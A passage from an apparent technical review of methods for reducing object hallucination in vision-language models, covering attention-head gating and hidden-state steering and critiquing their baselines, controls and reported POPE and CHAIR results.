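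DeP targets text more directly than the older methods, but it hasn't been tested with the same controls. Its baseline was also unusually weak. With DeP, LLaVA-1.5 scored 77.4% on POPE's adversarial questions. In tests by Yin and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5-7B with plain greedy decoding scored between 78.8% and 83.6% on adversarial questions from three image collections. Different prompts or settings may explain the gap, but until someone compares DeP and greedy decoding under the same conditions, part of DeP's gain could come from making up for a weak baseline.

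## Weakening text inside attention heads

Contrastive decoding corrects the logits after the model has computed them. Other methods act earlier, by changing how much the text and the image contribute inside the attention heads. In their developers' tests, captions named an absent object roughly 30% to 45% less often with these methods. The tests give much less evidence that the improvement comes from blocking a text shortcut.

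### Attention as a measure of influence

Two methods from 2024, PAI and OPERA, started this line of work. PAI increases attention to the image tokens by a fixed factor. OPERA modifies beam search, a decoding method that extends several candidate answers in parallel. OPERA lowers the score of candidates that rely too heavily on earlier tokens, and sometimes goes back and rechooses a token.

Later methods often use attention to decide where to intervene. A common measure is the visual attention share, the sum of a head's attention weights on image tokens. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating*, explain why a large share doesn't show that the image determined the answer.

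One reason is that a head multiplies each attention weight by the content it copies from that token, and the results can cancel out. Suppose the question is "Is there a traffic light in the image?" and a head splits its attention equally between two image tokens. The token showing a pole pushes the answer towards "yes", and the token showing empty sky pushes it equally towards "no". The visual attention share is 100%, but the image's net effect through this head is zero.

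The image tokens' share of attention also depends on the text. Because attention weights sum to 1, this share falls as an answer grows longer and rises when the text tokens' scores fall, even if no image token matches the query any better.

Cheng and colleagues also prove that attention weights alone don't determine the direction of the image's effect. For any set of weights, reversing the contents of the image tokens reverses the effect but leaves the share of attention unchanged.

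On POPE's popular split, the share did correlate (0.58) with the size of the image's estimated effect on the answer, but it didn't predict the direction. The image pushed towards "no" in 50.3% of all cases and in 51.5% of cases in the top tenth by share. Cheng and colleagues present this as evidence that heads with a high share often carry "harmful" visual content, but a model that used its images perfectly could produce the same figures, because "no" is the right answer to half of POPE's questions.

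### Splitting a head's output

Their own method, Causal Route Gating, measures the effect on the answer instead. A head's output is a weighted sum over tokens, so it splits exactly into two parts:

head output = sum over image tokens + sum over text tokens

The first part is the head's image route and the second is its text route, which includes both the prompt and the generated text. The method multiplies each part by a number called a gate:

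gated output = image gate × image route + text gate × text route

Both gates are 1 in the unmodified model. The gates act after the softmax, so weakening the text doesn't give the image tokens extra weight.

To measure what each route contributes, the method compares the normal score of an answer with the score when one gate of one head is 0:

visual effect = score(1, 1) − score(0, 1)

text effect = score(1, 1) − score(1, 0)

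The first number in each pair of brackets is the image gate and the second is the text gate. For yes/no questions, the score is the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no". For captions, it is the log-probability of the token the model is about to write.

Switching off the two routes in each of LLaVA-1.5-7B's 1,024 heads, one route at a time, would take 2,048 extra runs per token. Causal Route Gating instead estimates all the effects from a single gradient, which gives the rate at which the score changes with each number in a head's output. To estimate a route's effect, it multiplies these rates by the numbers in that route and adds up the results.

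Suppose a head's output has only two numbers, and the score rises at a rate of 0.5 as the first increases and falls at a rate of 1 as the second increases. The image route contributes (0.4, 0.6) to this output, so its estimated effect on the score is 0.5 × 0.4 − 1 × 0.6 = −0.4. The text route contributes (0.6, −0.6), so its estimated effect is 0.5 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.6 = +0.9.

The estimate assumes that the rates stay constant while a route fades out. Cheng and colleagues tested this on 50 POPE questions by switching off the routes of 32 heads per question. The estimated sign was right for 93% of the image routes and 90% of the text routes, and both signs were right for 87% of the heads. The method depends mainly on these signs, so it misclassifies about one head in eight.

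### From conflict to gate

The two signs determine what happens to a head:

| Visual effect | Text effect | Type | Text gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | Agreement | 1 |
| − | − | Agreement | 1 |
| + | − | Conflict-A | 0.5 to 1 |
| − | + | Conflict-B | 0 to 0.5 |

Conflict-B is the typical text shortcut, in which the text supports an answer that the image opposes. In Conflict-A, the image supports the answer and the text opposes it, so the method weakens the text only mildly. The image gate is always 1.

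Within each type of conflict, the method selects the heads that depend most on text. It ranks them by the Visual Reliance Index:

index = |visual effect| / (|visual effect| + |text effect|)

The head in the example has a visual effect of −0.4 and a text effect of +0.9, so its index is 0.4 / 1.3, or about 0.31. It is a Conflict-B head, and more than two thirds of its influence comes from text.

The gate depends on the head's rank among the *k* selected heads. The lowest index gets the strongest suppression, and a parameter γ controls how quickly the suppression weakens down the ranking. LLaVA-1.5 uses *k* = 9 and γ = 0.5 on POPE's adversarial split. If our head ranks third of nine, it is a quarter of the way down the list. The square root of 0.25 is 0.5, so the gate is halfway between 0 and 0.5, at 0.25. This reduces the text effect from 0.9 to about 0.23. The head's total effect changes from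 a push of about 0.5 towards "yes" to a push of about 0.17 towards "no".

The model then repeats the step with the new gates and writes a token, and the method starts again for the next one.

The rule treats the two answers to yes/no questions unequally, because the score always measures support for "yes". If the text wrongly pushes the model towards "no", the rule classifies the head as Conflict-A and gives it only the mild treatment.

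### Results on POPE and CHAIR

Cheng and colleagues compared Causal Route Gating with VCD, OPERA, PAI and the steering method VTI. Recall is the share of the objects in a photo that the caption mentions:

| LLaVA-1.5-7B | POPE random, accuracy | POPE adversarial, accuracy | CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 83.3% | 79.0% | 52.8% | 15.9% | 77.3% |
| VCD | 87.7% | 80.9% | 51.6% | 14.9% | 77.2% |
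| OPERA | 89.2% | 81.2% | 44.6% | 12.8% | 78.5% |
| PAI | 86.3% | 83.2% | 39.1% | 12.4% | 76.9% |
| VTI | 89.5% | 82.6% | 37.6% | 12.9% | 79.3% |
| Causal Route Gating | 90.3% | 84.4% | 34.2% | 11.2% | 77.8% |

CHAIR-S fell from 52.8% to 34.2% while recall stayed the same and the average caption grew from 93 to 98 tokens, so the drop isn't due to omissions. On AMBER, the share of responses with a hallucination fell from 36.7% to 23.2%, while the share of real objects mentioned rose from 49.4% to 53.3%.

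Average POPE accuracy also rose for larger models, from 83.1% to 87.9% for LLaVA-1.5-13B, from 84.3% to 89.9% for Qwen2.5-VL-32B, and from 83.2% to 89.7% for LLaVA-NeXT-34B. Adding VCD to the gates changed accuracy by at most about half a percentage point.

Each token took 139 milliseconds, compared with 61 for the unmodified model, 123 for VCD and 436 for OPERA. Most of the extra time came from running the model a second time with the gates in place. Computing the gradient accounted for only 6% of the total, and memory use hardly changed.

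The POPE gains from gating are probably much smaller than they look. Cheng and colleagues say they use greedy decoding by default, but their scores for the unmodified LLaVA-1.5 match those of Leng and colleagues to the second decimal on all three splits. Leng and colleagues averaged their scores over five runs with sampling. When Yin and colleagues used greedy decoding, the same model scored 87.1% on the random split and 83.6% on the adversarial one. Compared with these figures, the gains would be 3.2 and 0.8 percentage points instead of 7.0 and 5.5.

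Some of the F1 scores are also wrong. Half of POPE's correct answers are "yes", so an accuracy of 88.4% implies an F1 of at least 86.9%, even if every mistake is a missed object, but the score given for LLaVA-1.5 on the popular split is 86.5%. Two of the F1 scores for Qwen2.5-VL-7B are impossible for the same reason.

The caption results are more robust. Bendre and colleagues measured a CHAIR-S of 50.0% for LLaVA-1.5-7B with greedy decoding, and most of the drop to 34.2% would remain with that figure as the baseline.

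### Whether conflicts explain the gain

To find out which type of conflict mattered, Cheng and colleagues applied the gates to one type at a time:

| LLaVA-1.5-7B | POPE, average accuracy | CHAIR-S |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 81.4% | 52.8% |
| Gates on Conflict-A heads only | 87.3% | 35.2% |
| Gates on Conflict-B heads only | 87.5% | 34.7% |
| Gates on both | 87.7% | 34.2% |

On POPE, weakening the text in only one type of head improves the score by 5.9 or 6.1 points, depending on the type, and weakening it in both improves the score by 6.3. This suggests that the two types don't provide complementary signals, although the paper concludes that they do. Weakening the text in Conflict-A heads pushes the answer towards "yes", and doing so in Conflict-B heads pushes it towards "no". If each push corrected its own kind of error, the separate gains should roughly add up. The two gains more likely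 share a cause, and the sampled baseline is an obvious candidate.

The caption result for Conflict-A is harder to explain. In these heads, the text counts against the token the model has chosen, so weakening the text makes that token more probable. This shouldn't directly remove a wrong object, yet CHAIR-S fell by more than 17 points. In another test, gating only the first token of each caption lowered CHAIR-S to 45.3%, although captions rarely name an object first. The gates may change stored hidden states that later tokens use, or weakening text in these layers may make the model more cautious generally. Either effect would reduce hallucination without resolving a conflict over any particular word.

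Applying the same gates to random heads would help settle this. Rudman and colleagues used such a control for the heads that copy false text from prompts, but Cheng and colleagues report none. It is also unclear how selective the method is, because the main text describes *k* as the total number of heads of each type, while the appendix describes it as the number per layer. With the CHAIR setting of *k* = 11, the first description gives 22 heads and the second gives up to 264 of the 384 heads in the affected layers. Cheng and colleagues also tuned *k* and γ separately for each benchmark and each POPE split, which favours their method in the comparison.

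Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) take a related approach in *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination*. They distinguish heads that drive the error from heads that counteract it, and intervene only when they detect a conflict between modalities.

### Where gating can't help

Gating helps only when the image and text routes disagree. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a pink banana that the image encoder has already encoded as something like a yellow one. Both routes then favour "yellow", and weakening the text can't recover the pink. Cheng and colleagues also don't expect the method to correct misread text or faulty reasoning. When the image is too blurred to be sure, the gated model tends to express doubt where the unmodified one would guess, which is less helpful if the guess would have been right. The method also requires access to the model's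 activations and gradients, so it doesn't work through a commercial interface that returns only text.

They don't discuss what the text tokens contain. The split identifies exactly which tokens the information comes from, but the question tokens also carry visual evidence. LLaVA-1.5 needed that evidence for POPE in the masking experiment by Qian and colleagues. A head's text route may therefore contain the evidence that the method is meant to protect.

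With a photo of a blue school bus, for example, a head that copies "blue" from the word "bus" in the question counts as text-driven. If some image tokens push against "blue", the method weakens the correct answer. This damage can't be widespread on the tests used, since scores on MME's colour and position questions rose. But the Visual Reliance Index measures reliance on image tokens, which can differ from reliance on the image.

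### Owl

In Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), *Causally-Grounded Dual-Path Attention Intervention for Object Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs*, the starting point is a trade-off in LLaVA-1.5. Increasing attention to the image reduced hallucination but shortened the captions, and increasing attention to the text did the reverse. Their method, Owl, therefore adjusts both. In each layer, it computes a ratio:

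ratio = average attention per image token / average attention per text token

Owl compares this ratio with a threshold taken from 2,000 captions with hallucinations. The threshold is the 80th percentile for the hallucinated words, so most of those words fall below it. Owl then runs two versions of the model, one with more attention to the image and less to the text, and the other with the opposite. It makes both adjustments stronger when the ratio is below the threshold.

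For LLaVA-1.5, the basic settings raise image attention by 40% and lower text attention by 50% in the first version. If the ratio is half the threshold, these should become 50% and 60%. (As printed, the formula gives a negative adjustment in this case, which contradicts the description, so there is probably a sign error.) The final step is contrastive decoding, with the text-heavy version as the degraded run:

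new score = 1.2 × log P(image-heavy version) − 0.2 × log P(text-heavy version)

The subtraction requires a model that repeats the text-driven error. A model that attends too much to text may well do this, unlike one given VCD's noisy photo, but Yu and colleagues don't test whether it does.

LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-S was 47.4% with greedy decoding, 31.8% with PAI and 26.2% with Owl. Its CHAIR-I was 16.4%, 10.3% and 8.1%, respectively. Captions averaged 109 words or tokens with greedy decoding, 85 with PAI and 98 with Owl, so shorter captions explain little of Owl's advantage over PAI.

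The POPE results are harder to believe. Owl scored 90.2% on the random split and 90.5% on the adversarial split, and VCD, OPERA and PAI also did better on the adversarial questions. Those questions are the hardest in nearly all other studies, and Cheng and colleagues measured 83.2% for PAI on them, while Yu and colleagues report 90.3%. Yu and colleagues also report the best of 20 runs, which favours any method whose results vary.

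Like the visual attention share, Owl's ratio doesn't reflect what the tokens contain, and it rises whenever text scores fall. Yu and colleagues varied the strength of each adjustment but didn't compare adaptive adjustments with ones that don't depend on the ratio, so it is unclear whether measuring the ratio adds anything beyond PAI's fixed scaling and the contrast between the two versions.

### CausalLens

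The methods described so far at least double the running time or, like PAI, treat all heads alike. *CausalLens* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) aims to avoid both problems by strengthening selected heads in a single run. The method splits each head into three parts, for the image, the user's text and the system prompt, the fixed instruction that precedes every conversation. It then selects heads whose attention is concentrated on particular regions of the image rather than spread evenly. In layers 10 to 20, it strengthens the image part of those heads and subtracts the system prompt's part.

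Unusually, CausalLens subtracts the contribution of the system prompt rather than that of the user's text. According to the *CausalLens* supplement, system prompt tokens absorb over 60% of the attention, while the user's text contains commands that the model needs. This is another reason to distrust attention shares, since a standard instruction can take most of the attention without favouring any answer about the photo. CausalLens also doesn't target the text that would cause a shortcut. The system prompt is the same whether the user calls a yellow bus yellow or red, so subtracting its contribution can't remove a false claim from the question.

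Papernotes' online summary of the CausalLens paper gives the main scores for LLaVA-1.5-7B. With CausalLens, CHAIR-S fell from 26.4% to 18.7% for captions of at most 64 tokens. Accuracy on adversarial POPE questions, averaged over three image collections, rose from 77.9% to 81.6%. VAF, an earlier method that also strengthens image attention in a single run, reached 80.1%. Ji and colleagues report that CausalLens takes 4% longer than ordinary decoding.

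They also ran a control for their choice of heads. Removing the five heads with the most concentrated attention lowered POPE accuracy from 87.9% to 54.8%, while removing those with the least concentrated attention had almost no effect. The first five heads are necessary for answering, though removing a head also removes the text it carries. The choice of layers has weaker support. On adversarial questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B's F1 was 85.2% when the method acted on the middle layers, 84.7% on the first 30% and 84.9% on the last 30%. If the image lost its influence specifically in the middle of the network, the gap should be larger.

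### CausalMM

CausalMM, which Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2025) present in *Mitigating Modality Prior-Induced Hallucinations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, doesn't try to find a better balance of attention. It replaces the model's attention with a meaningless pattern and measures what is lost. One extra run does this in the image encoder and another does it in the language model:

new logit = normal + γ × [(normal − scrambled encoder) + (normal − scrambled language model)]

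The method was tested with random, uniform and reversed attention, as well as shuffled attention in the encoder, and random attention worked best. The difference between the normal and scrambled runs is supposed to be the causal effect of attention, free of the model's priors. But the language model attends to both image and text tokens, so scrambling its attention disrupts its use of both. The method can show which answers depend on normal attention, but not whether they depend on the image or the prompt.

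On POPE, CausalMM raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 83.5% to 88.9% on the random split and from 78.6% to 83.7% on the adversarial split. All of these experiments used sampling, with no greedy baseline. The 83.7% adversarial score is almost the same as the 83.6% that Yin and colleagues measured with greedy decoding alone. On open questions graded by GPT-4o, the overall score rose only slightly, from 84.7 to 85.0.

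VLind-Bench is more relevant to text shortcuts because it was built to measure reliance on language priors. CausalMM's reported gain on it is 143.7 points across six scores. In one reported failure, the model is asked whether a fridge contains strawberry-flavoured yogurt and wrongly answers "yes" with or without CausalMM.

### Baselines and controls compared

The four methods differ in what they measure and change, and their published gains rest on different baselines:

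| | Causal Route Gating | Owl | CausalLens | CausalMM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Effect of each route on the answer | Attention per image token relative to text token | How concentrated image attention is | Difference from scrambled attention |
| What it changes | Text part of conflicting heads | Attention in two versions, then logits | Image and system-prompt parts of heads | Logits |
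| CHAIR-S, LLaVA-1.5 | 52.8% → 34.2% | 47.4% → 26.2% | 26.4% → 18.7% | 47.4% → 35.8% (tested by Yu and colleagues) |
| POPE adversarial accuracy, LLaVA-1.5 | 79.0% → 84.4% | 80.2% → 90.5% | 77.9% → 81.6% | 78.6% → 83.7% |
| Ordinary decoding used for comparison | Described as greedy, but POPE scores match sampling | Greedy, beam search and sampling | Not stated in the supplement | Sampling |
| Control for the heads or layers chosen | One conflict type at a time, several layer ranges | None | Least concentrated heads, other layers | Other patterns, other layers |

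Only Owl has a clearly labelled greedy baseline. Owl and CausalMM also subtract logits, so the controls that Bendre and colleagues proposed for contrastive decoding apply to them. CausalMM's formula includes the terms of a plausibility constraint, although as printed they cancel in the softmax. If the code applies that constraint, the constraint could account for part of the gain over sampling without any change to attention.

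The more useful control for Causal Route Gating and CausalLens is to make changes of the same size in other heads. Rudman and colleagues paired a prompt about a purple banana with an image of a yellow one, which would be a better test than POPE here too because the experimenter would know which text the method should weaken. The gates should close mainly on heads that copy "purple" and stay open when the banana really is purple.

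## Editing hidden states

Some methods edit the hidden state itself rather than what attention heads add to it. Most look for a direction that separates grounded answers from hallucinated ones, then push the model's states along that direction or remove it from them. Some reduce hallucination in captions about as much as the attention methods do. Why they work is less certain, and in one model most of the improvement came from answering "Uncertain" more often.

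### Finding and using a direction

A hidden state of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. To find a direction in that space, the experimenter runs the model on grounded and hallucinated answers, saves the states at a chosen layer and position, and subtracts one average from the other:

r = average hallucinated state − average grounded state

If the examples come in matched pairs, principal component analysis can instead find the main direction of the differences within pairs, which reduces the influence of any single example.

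There are two common ways to use the result. Steering adds a fixed vector to every state h, where α sets the strength and d points towards grounded answers (here d = −r):

new state = h + α·d

Projection removes the part of h that lies along r. It uses r̂, which is r divided by its own length, and the dot product r̂·h, which measures how far h extends in that direction:

new state = h − α·(r̂·h)·r̂

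Suppose states have only two numbers, the average grounded state is (1, 1) and the average hallucinated state is (4, 5). Then r is (3, 4), its length is 5, and r̂ is (0.6, 0.8). The hallucinated average extends 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.4 along r̂. Projection with α = 1 subtracts 6.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.84, 5.12) from it. Doing the same for the grounded average gives:

| | Original | After steering, α = 1 | After projection, α = 1 |
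|---|---|---|---|
| Average hallucinated state | (4, 5) | (1, 1) | (0.16, −0.12) |
| Average grounded state | (1, 1) | (−2, −3) | (0.16, −0.12) |

Steering moves the average hallucinated state exactly onto the average grounded state, but it shifts already grounded states just as far. Projection moves both averages to the same point by deleting the difference between them, which doesn't turn a hallucinated state into a grounded one. The effect on the answer depends on how later layers would have used the deleted information.

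Neither formula separates the possible causes of the difference. If the hallucinated examples are also longer or more confident than the grounded ones, the direction will reflect those differences too.

### VTI, an early method

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2024) introduced visual and textual intervention (VTI) in *Reducing Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models via Latent Space Steering*. They traced some hallucinations to unstable image features. When they added noise to images, about 15% of the encoder's features varied a lot. Averaging the features over many noisy copies of an image reduced hallucination, but adding noise without averaging increased it.

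Averaging over copies of every new image would be slow, so VTI estimates the effect of averaging in advance from 50 examples. It uses much the same comparisons as the later method of Li, Qu and colleagues. For each example, VTI subtracts the image's original hidden state from the average for its masked copies, and the state for a hallucinated caption from the state for the true one. It reduces the visual and textual differences to one direction each per layer and adds these directions to every layer of the image encoder and the language model.

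VTI raised average POPE accuracy from 79.8% to 86.5% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 83.5% to 85.2% for Qwen-VL. Its visual half changes only the encoder, so it acts on the image route. The textual half is harder to classify because a caption with invented objects probably mentions more objects than the true one. Steering away from such captions could therefore make the model more accurate or just make it mention fewer objects.

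Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction*, found evidence for the second reading. They gave the model the same caption with and without VTI and, at each word, measured the gap between the logit of the end-of-text token and the highest logit among all other tokens. VTI narrowed this gap throughout the caption, which makes the model more likely to stop. As they increased the steering strength, hallucinations became rarer and captions shorter. They conclude that VTI reduces hallucinations by ending captions early, not by correcting them.

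Early stopping can't be the whole explanation. *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested VTI as a baseline on LLaVA-1.5. VTI lowered CHAIR-S from 52.8% to 36.9% but barely changed the average caption length (93.4 to 93.8) or the share of real objects mentioned (77.3% to 76.8%). Early stopping probably matters mainly at higher strengths.

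VTI can also damage other abilities. *Revis* (2026) reports that VTI lowered CHAIR-S from 14.0% to 9.0% but also lowered the MM-Vet score from 70.2 to 56.4. *Revis* also found that a direction meant to carry only visual information overlapped with the language prior. Steering along that direction made results collapse at higher strengths, so *Revis* removes the overlap before steering.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues instead train a small module to disturb the image tokens so that the probabilities of the most likely next words move towards those the model would give for a blurred or masked image, while the probabilities of less likely words stay the same. They derive the direction from this more selective disturbance.

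### Errors people notice and errors they miss

*Steering the Verifiability of Multimodal AI Hallucinations* (Pang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examines whether errors that people easily notice have a different direction in a model's hidden states from errors that they tend to miss. Forty volunteers looked at images with short descriptions, some of which contained one wrong word, and had 15 seconds to find any error. Five people judged each description. An error counted as obvious if at least four found it, and as elusive if at most two did, or if three did but the median response took more than 12 seconds. For example, only one in five noticed that a boat was not made of wood. The final set had 351 obvious errors, 219 elusive ones and 689 correct descriptions.

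The models answered "Yes", "No" or "Uncertain" when asked whether each description matched its image. For each type of error, Pang and colleagues subtracted the average hidden state for correct descriptions from the average for wrong ones, at the formatting tokens between the question and the answer. They tried the resulting direction from every layer and position, and kept the one whose removal most reduced wrong answers on held-out examples without much affecting answers about correct descriptions. They then projected that direction out at every layer, with α between 0.7 and 0.9.

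The table shows how the probability of each answer changed, in percentage points:

| Model and direction removed | Obvious errors, wrong answer | Obvious errors, right answer | Obvious errors, "Uncertain" | Correct descriptions, right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, obvious | −32.1 | +5.8 | +26.3 | −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, elusive | −19.6 | +2.5 | +17.1 | −3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, obvious | −8.1 | +9.1 | −1.1 | +5.7 |
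| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, elusive | −17.4 | +17.0 | +0.4 | −1.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, obvious | −35.3 | +32.8 | +2.5 | +1.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, elusive | −17.5 | +18.5 | −0.9 | −3.3 |

In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, "Uncertain" replaced over four fifths of the wrong answers that were eliminated. Pang and colleagues describe the rise in uncertainty as limited, which doesn't fit this model. The rise was still selective, because "Uncertain" increased by only 4 to 5 points on correct descriptions. The other two models rejected more false descriptions. A general shift towards "No" can't explain that, since it would have reduced their accuracy on correct descriptions much more.

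The evidence for two separate directions is weaker. At the chosen strengths, the "obvious" direction worked better on both types of error in two models, and the "elusive" one did in the third. The evidence for a difference comes from comparisons across many strengths, in which the elusive direction reduced elusive errors more when the two directions reduced obvious errors equally. The directions also became more alike in deeper layers, and a mixture of the two worked better than either alone.

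General ability changed little. Scores changed by −2.2 to +0.4 points on the Chinese version of MMBench, a broad multiple-choice test, and by −1.6 to +0.1 points on TextVQA, which requires reading text in images. At larger values of α, TextVQA accuracy dropped sharply.

This test comes closer than POPE to testing for a text shortcut, because the prompt contains a false statement and the model has to use the image to reject it. But the direction separates wrong descriptions from correct ones, not the model's wrong answers from its right ones, so it isn't obvious why removing it should help. The direction might capture something about the wording, and repeating the test without the images would show whether it does. If the edit still made the model reject false descriptions more often than true ones, the effect would have to come from the text alone.

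### Reusing the state that precedes the first word

*Context-aware* methods try to keep the influence of the image from fading as an answer grows. In Fazli, Wei and Zhu (2026), *Context-Aware Decoding for Faithful Vision-Language Generation*, the model saves one hidden state before it starts to write, and mixes it back in at every later word. They call this context embedding injection. The saved state, c, is the final-layer state of the last prompt token, from which the model predicts its first word. At each later step, the method blends c into the state at the current position in layer 10:

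new state = (1 − α)·h + α·c

In the static version α is constant, while the dynamic version raises α when the model seems unsure, judged by how early in the layers its final answer becomes probable. To measure this, it takes the most probable tokens at the final layer, uses the logit lens to find the probability each layer gives them, and averages over layers. Real objects scored higher than hallucinated ones on this measure. α is largest when the average is near zero and falls to zero along a cosine curve as the average rises. The printed formula takes the smaller of this value and zero, which would never inject anything, so it should presumably take the larger. The dynamic version runs the model twice per token because it needs the average to set α.

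With the dynamic version, results on long captions improved in all three models tested:

| | CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I | AMBER, responses with a hallucination | AMBER, real objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 55.2% → 34.0% | 17.6% → 10.9% | 48.1% → 25.0% | 50.4% → 48.1% |
| InstructBLIP | 55.6% → 32.2% | 16.6% → 8.7% | 53.5% → 30.0% | 52.7% → 51.9% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 33.0% → 26.4% | 9.4% → 7.3% | 51.3% → 46.6% | 60.6% → 60.4% |

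The static version did nearly as well on CHAIR-S, so most of the benefit there doesn't depend on detecting doubtful words. The models mentioned almost as many real objects as before, so they were not simply leaving things out.

Fazli and colleagues regard c as a summary of what the image shows. As support, they found that c was more similar to the output vectors of real objects than to those of hallucinated ones. But c also summarises the prompt. Huang (2026) points out in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a survey of 116 works, that the last prompt position can attend to everything before it without faithfully compressing all of it.

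The state c is computed before the model writes anything, so mixing it in dilutes the influence of the generated text. This could stop one invented object from leading to another, but it would also reinforce a false claim in the prompt. If a user asks for a description of "the red bus" and the bus is yellow, c may carry "red" into every word of the answer.

One of the paper's examples suggests a simpler mechanism. InstructBLIP was about to begin a sentence with "There", which would have led to a hallucination, and the injection changed the word to "The". Sentences that begin "There are" often introduce more objects, so the method may partly work by making the model return to objects it has already described. A good control would inject a c computed from the same prompt with a different image. If hallucination fell just as much, the visual content of c could not be the reason.

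### From causal tracing to an intervention

Li, Ye and colleagues chose where to intervene by measuring which parts of the network matter for recognising objects. They asked LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL-Chat about objects that were present in 500 MSCOCO images, added noise to each image, and replaced one activation at a time with its value from the run on the original image. The recovery rate is the share of the probability of "yes" lost to the noise that this replacement brings back, much like the restoration score of Lietzow and colleagues. They repeated this for each layer, for seven groups of tokens, and separately for attention outputs, feed-forward outputs and whole hidden states.

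Attention at the last token had a strong effect in the middle layers. Its weights on the object's image tokens and on the object's name in the question rose sharply around layer 15 of 32. This agrees with Qian and colleagues' masking experiments, because the last token can receive visual information from the question tokens as well as from the image tokens.

Their intervention, intermediate representation injection, repeats these middle-layer outputs later in the network. It takes the last token's attention outputs from the three layers with the highest recovery rates and adds them to the attention outputs of later layers that also have high rates:

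new output = old output + λ × sum of (recovery rate × earlier output)

It then rescales the result to its original length, and does the same with the feed-forward outputs. For LLaVA-1.5, λ is 0.26 for attention and 0.16 for feed-forward outputs. The method needs no second run and adds about 1% to the time per token.

LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-S fell from 52.8% to 34.6%, while its captions became slightly longer and mentioned slightly more real objects. In the newer Qwen2-VL-7B, CHAIR-S fell from 24.8% to 14.2%, but CHAIR-I fell only from 7.2% to 6.5%. This could happen if the captions mentioned fewer objects, but Li, Ye and colleagues don't report how long that model's captions were.

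On POPE's adversarial split, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy rose from 79.0% to 85.2%. The 79.0% for the unmodified model again matches the baseline Leng and colleagues measured with sampling. Against the baseline Yin and colleagues measured with greedy decoding, the gain would be only 1.6 points.

The tracing used only questions whose right answer was "yes", but the method probably does more than amplify whatever favours "yes". Its accuracy and F1 scores on POPE's adversarial split imply that correct "yes" answers rose from about 73% to 79% of questions about present objects, while wrong ones fell from 15% to 9% of questions about absent objects.

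Accuracy also depended on the choice of layers. Li, Ye and colleagues got 78.5% when they restricted the method to the first ten layers and 80.4% with the last ten. This shows that the middle layers are useful, but not that they carry only visual evidence. A middle-layer output can contain a false claim copied from the prompt, which the method would also amplify. Tracing prompts that contain false claims would show whether the outputs that restore the right answer differ from those that carry the wrong one.

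### Removing a text subspace

A single direction may not capture everything that text contributes, so some methods remove a subspace, the set of all combinations of several directions. An early example, Nullu, computes one hallucination subspace in advance and uses it for every image. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that Nullu makes the model use rare words more often but doesn't shorten captions.

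Lin, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *HulluEdit*, compute new subspaces for every word. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the method works as follows:

1. It saves the image tokens' states at layer 26.
2. It gives more weight to the image tokens most similar to the current final-layer state, and finds their eight main directions. These form the visual subspace.
3. It takes the states of recently generated words, removes everything that lies in the visual subspace, and finds the five main directions of what is left. These form the "anti-prior" subspace.
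4. It splits the current state into a visual part, a prior part and a remainder, and shrinks the last two:

new state = visual part + prior part / (1 + a + b) + remainder / (1 + a)

The number a grows as the visual part makes up less of the state's squared length, and b grows as the prior part makes up more of it. The method edits a state only if the visual part's share is low or the prior part's share is high.

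Suppose the visual part has 40% of the squared length, the prior part 20% and the remainder 40%. With the published settings, a is 0.6 × 0.6/0.4 = 0.9 and b is 0.26 × 0.2/0.8 = 0.065. The method then multiplies the prior part by 0.51 and the remainder by 0.53, so it shrinks everything outside the eight visual directions almost equally. Calling the second subspace a language prior therefore suggests that the method is more selective than it is. That subspace also comes from generated text, so it isn't a language prior in the usual sense.

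The results come with a greedy baseline on POPE, where LLaVA-1.5's adversarial accuracy rose from 77.6% to 82.5%. On captions of up to 64 tokens, the parts contributed as follows:

| LLaVA-1.5-7B | CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 20.4% | 7.1% |
| Shrinks only the remainder | 16.8% | 5.9% |
| Shrinks only the prior part | 14.7% | 5.4% |
| Shrinks both | 13.0% | 4.2% |
| Shrinks both, in every state | 22.9% | 7.7% |

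Editing the five text directions has a larger effect than editing the remainder, which is some evidence that the edit blocks a text route. Shrinking five random non-visual directions by the same amount would be a stricter comparison. Editing every state made captions worse than no edit (last row), so the results depend heavily on choosing when to edit.

Lin and colleagues prove that the edit leaves the visual subspace untouched, but that subspace covers only eight directions. On MME, LLaVA-1.5's counting score fell from 118 to 105, while its position score rose from 104 to 127. Lin and colleagues suggest that information about number lies outside the eight directions, in which case the edit was removing visual evidence. In the newer Qwen2.5-VL, CHAIR-S fell from 15.6% to 13.2%, CHAIR-I barely changed, and the model mentioned a slightly smaller share of the real objects.

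### Separating text, image and caution

Huang recommends comparing an edit with random directions of equal size to see how much of the effect comes from disturbing the model in any direction. The survey also proposes counting repairs and harms separately, because an edit that corrects 10 wrong answers and spoils none has the same net gain as one that corrects 25 and spoils 15. Steering by Nooralahzadeh and colleagues had a net gain of 11 images out of 293, but that figure doesn't show whether it also spoiled correct answers.

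Those counts don't show which route changed. Applying the rule that Barua and colleagues fitted before and after an edit, with blurred images and scrambled text, could show this. An edit that blocks the text route should lower the weight on text evidence, and one that strengthens the image route should raise the weight on visual evidence. An edit that pushes the model towards one answer by a fixed amount would change the score equally whatever the evidence. An edit that makes the model more cautious might change neither weight, because the rule compares only two answers, but the model would give neither answer more often.

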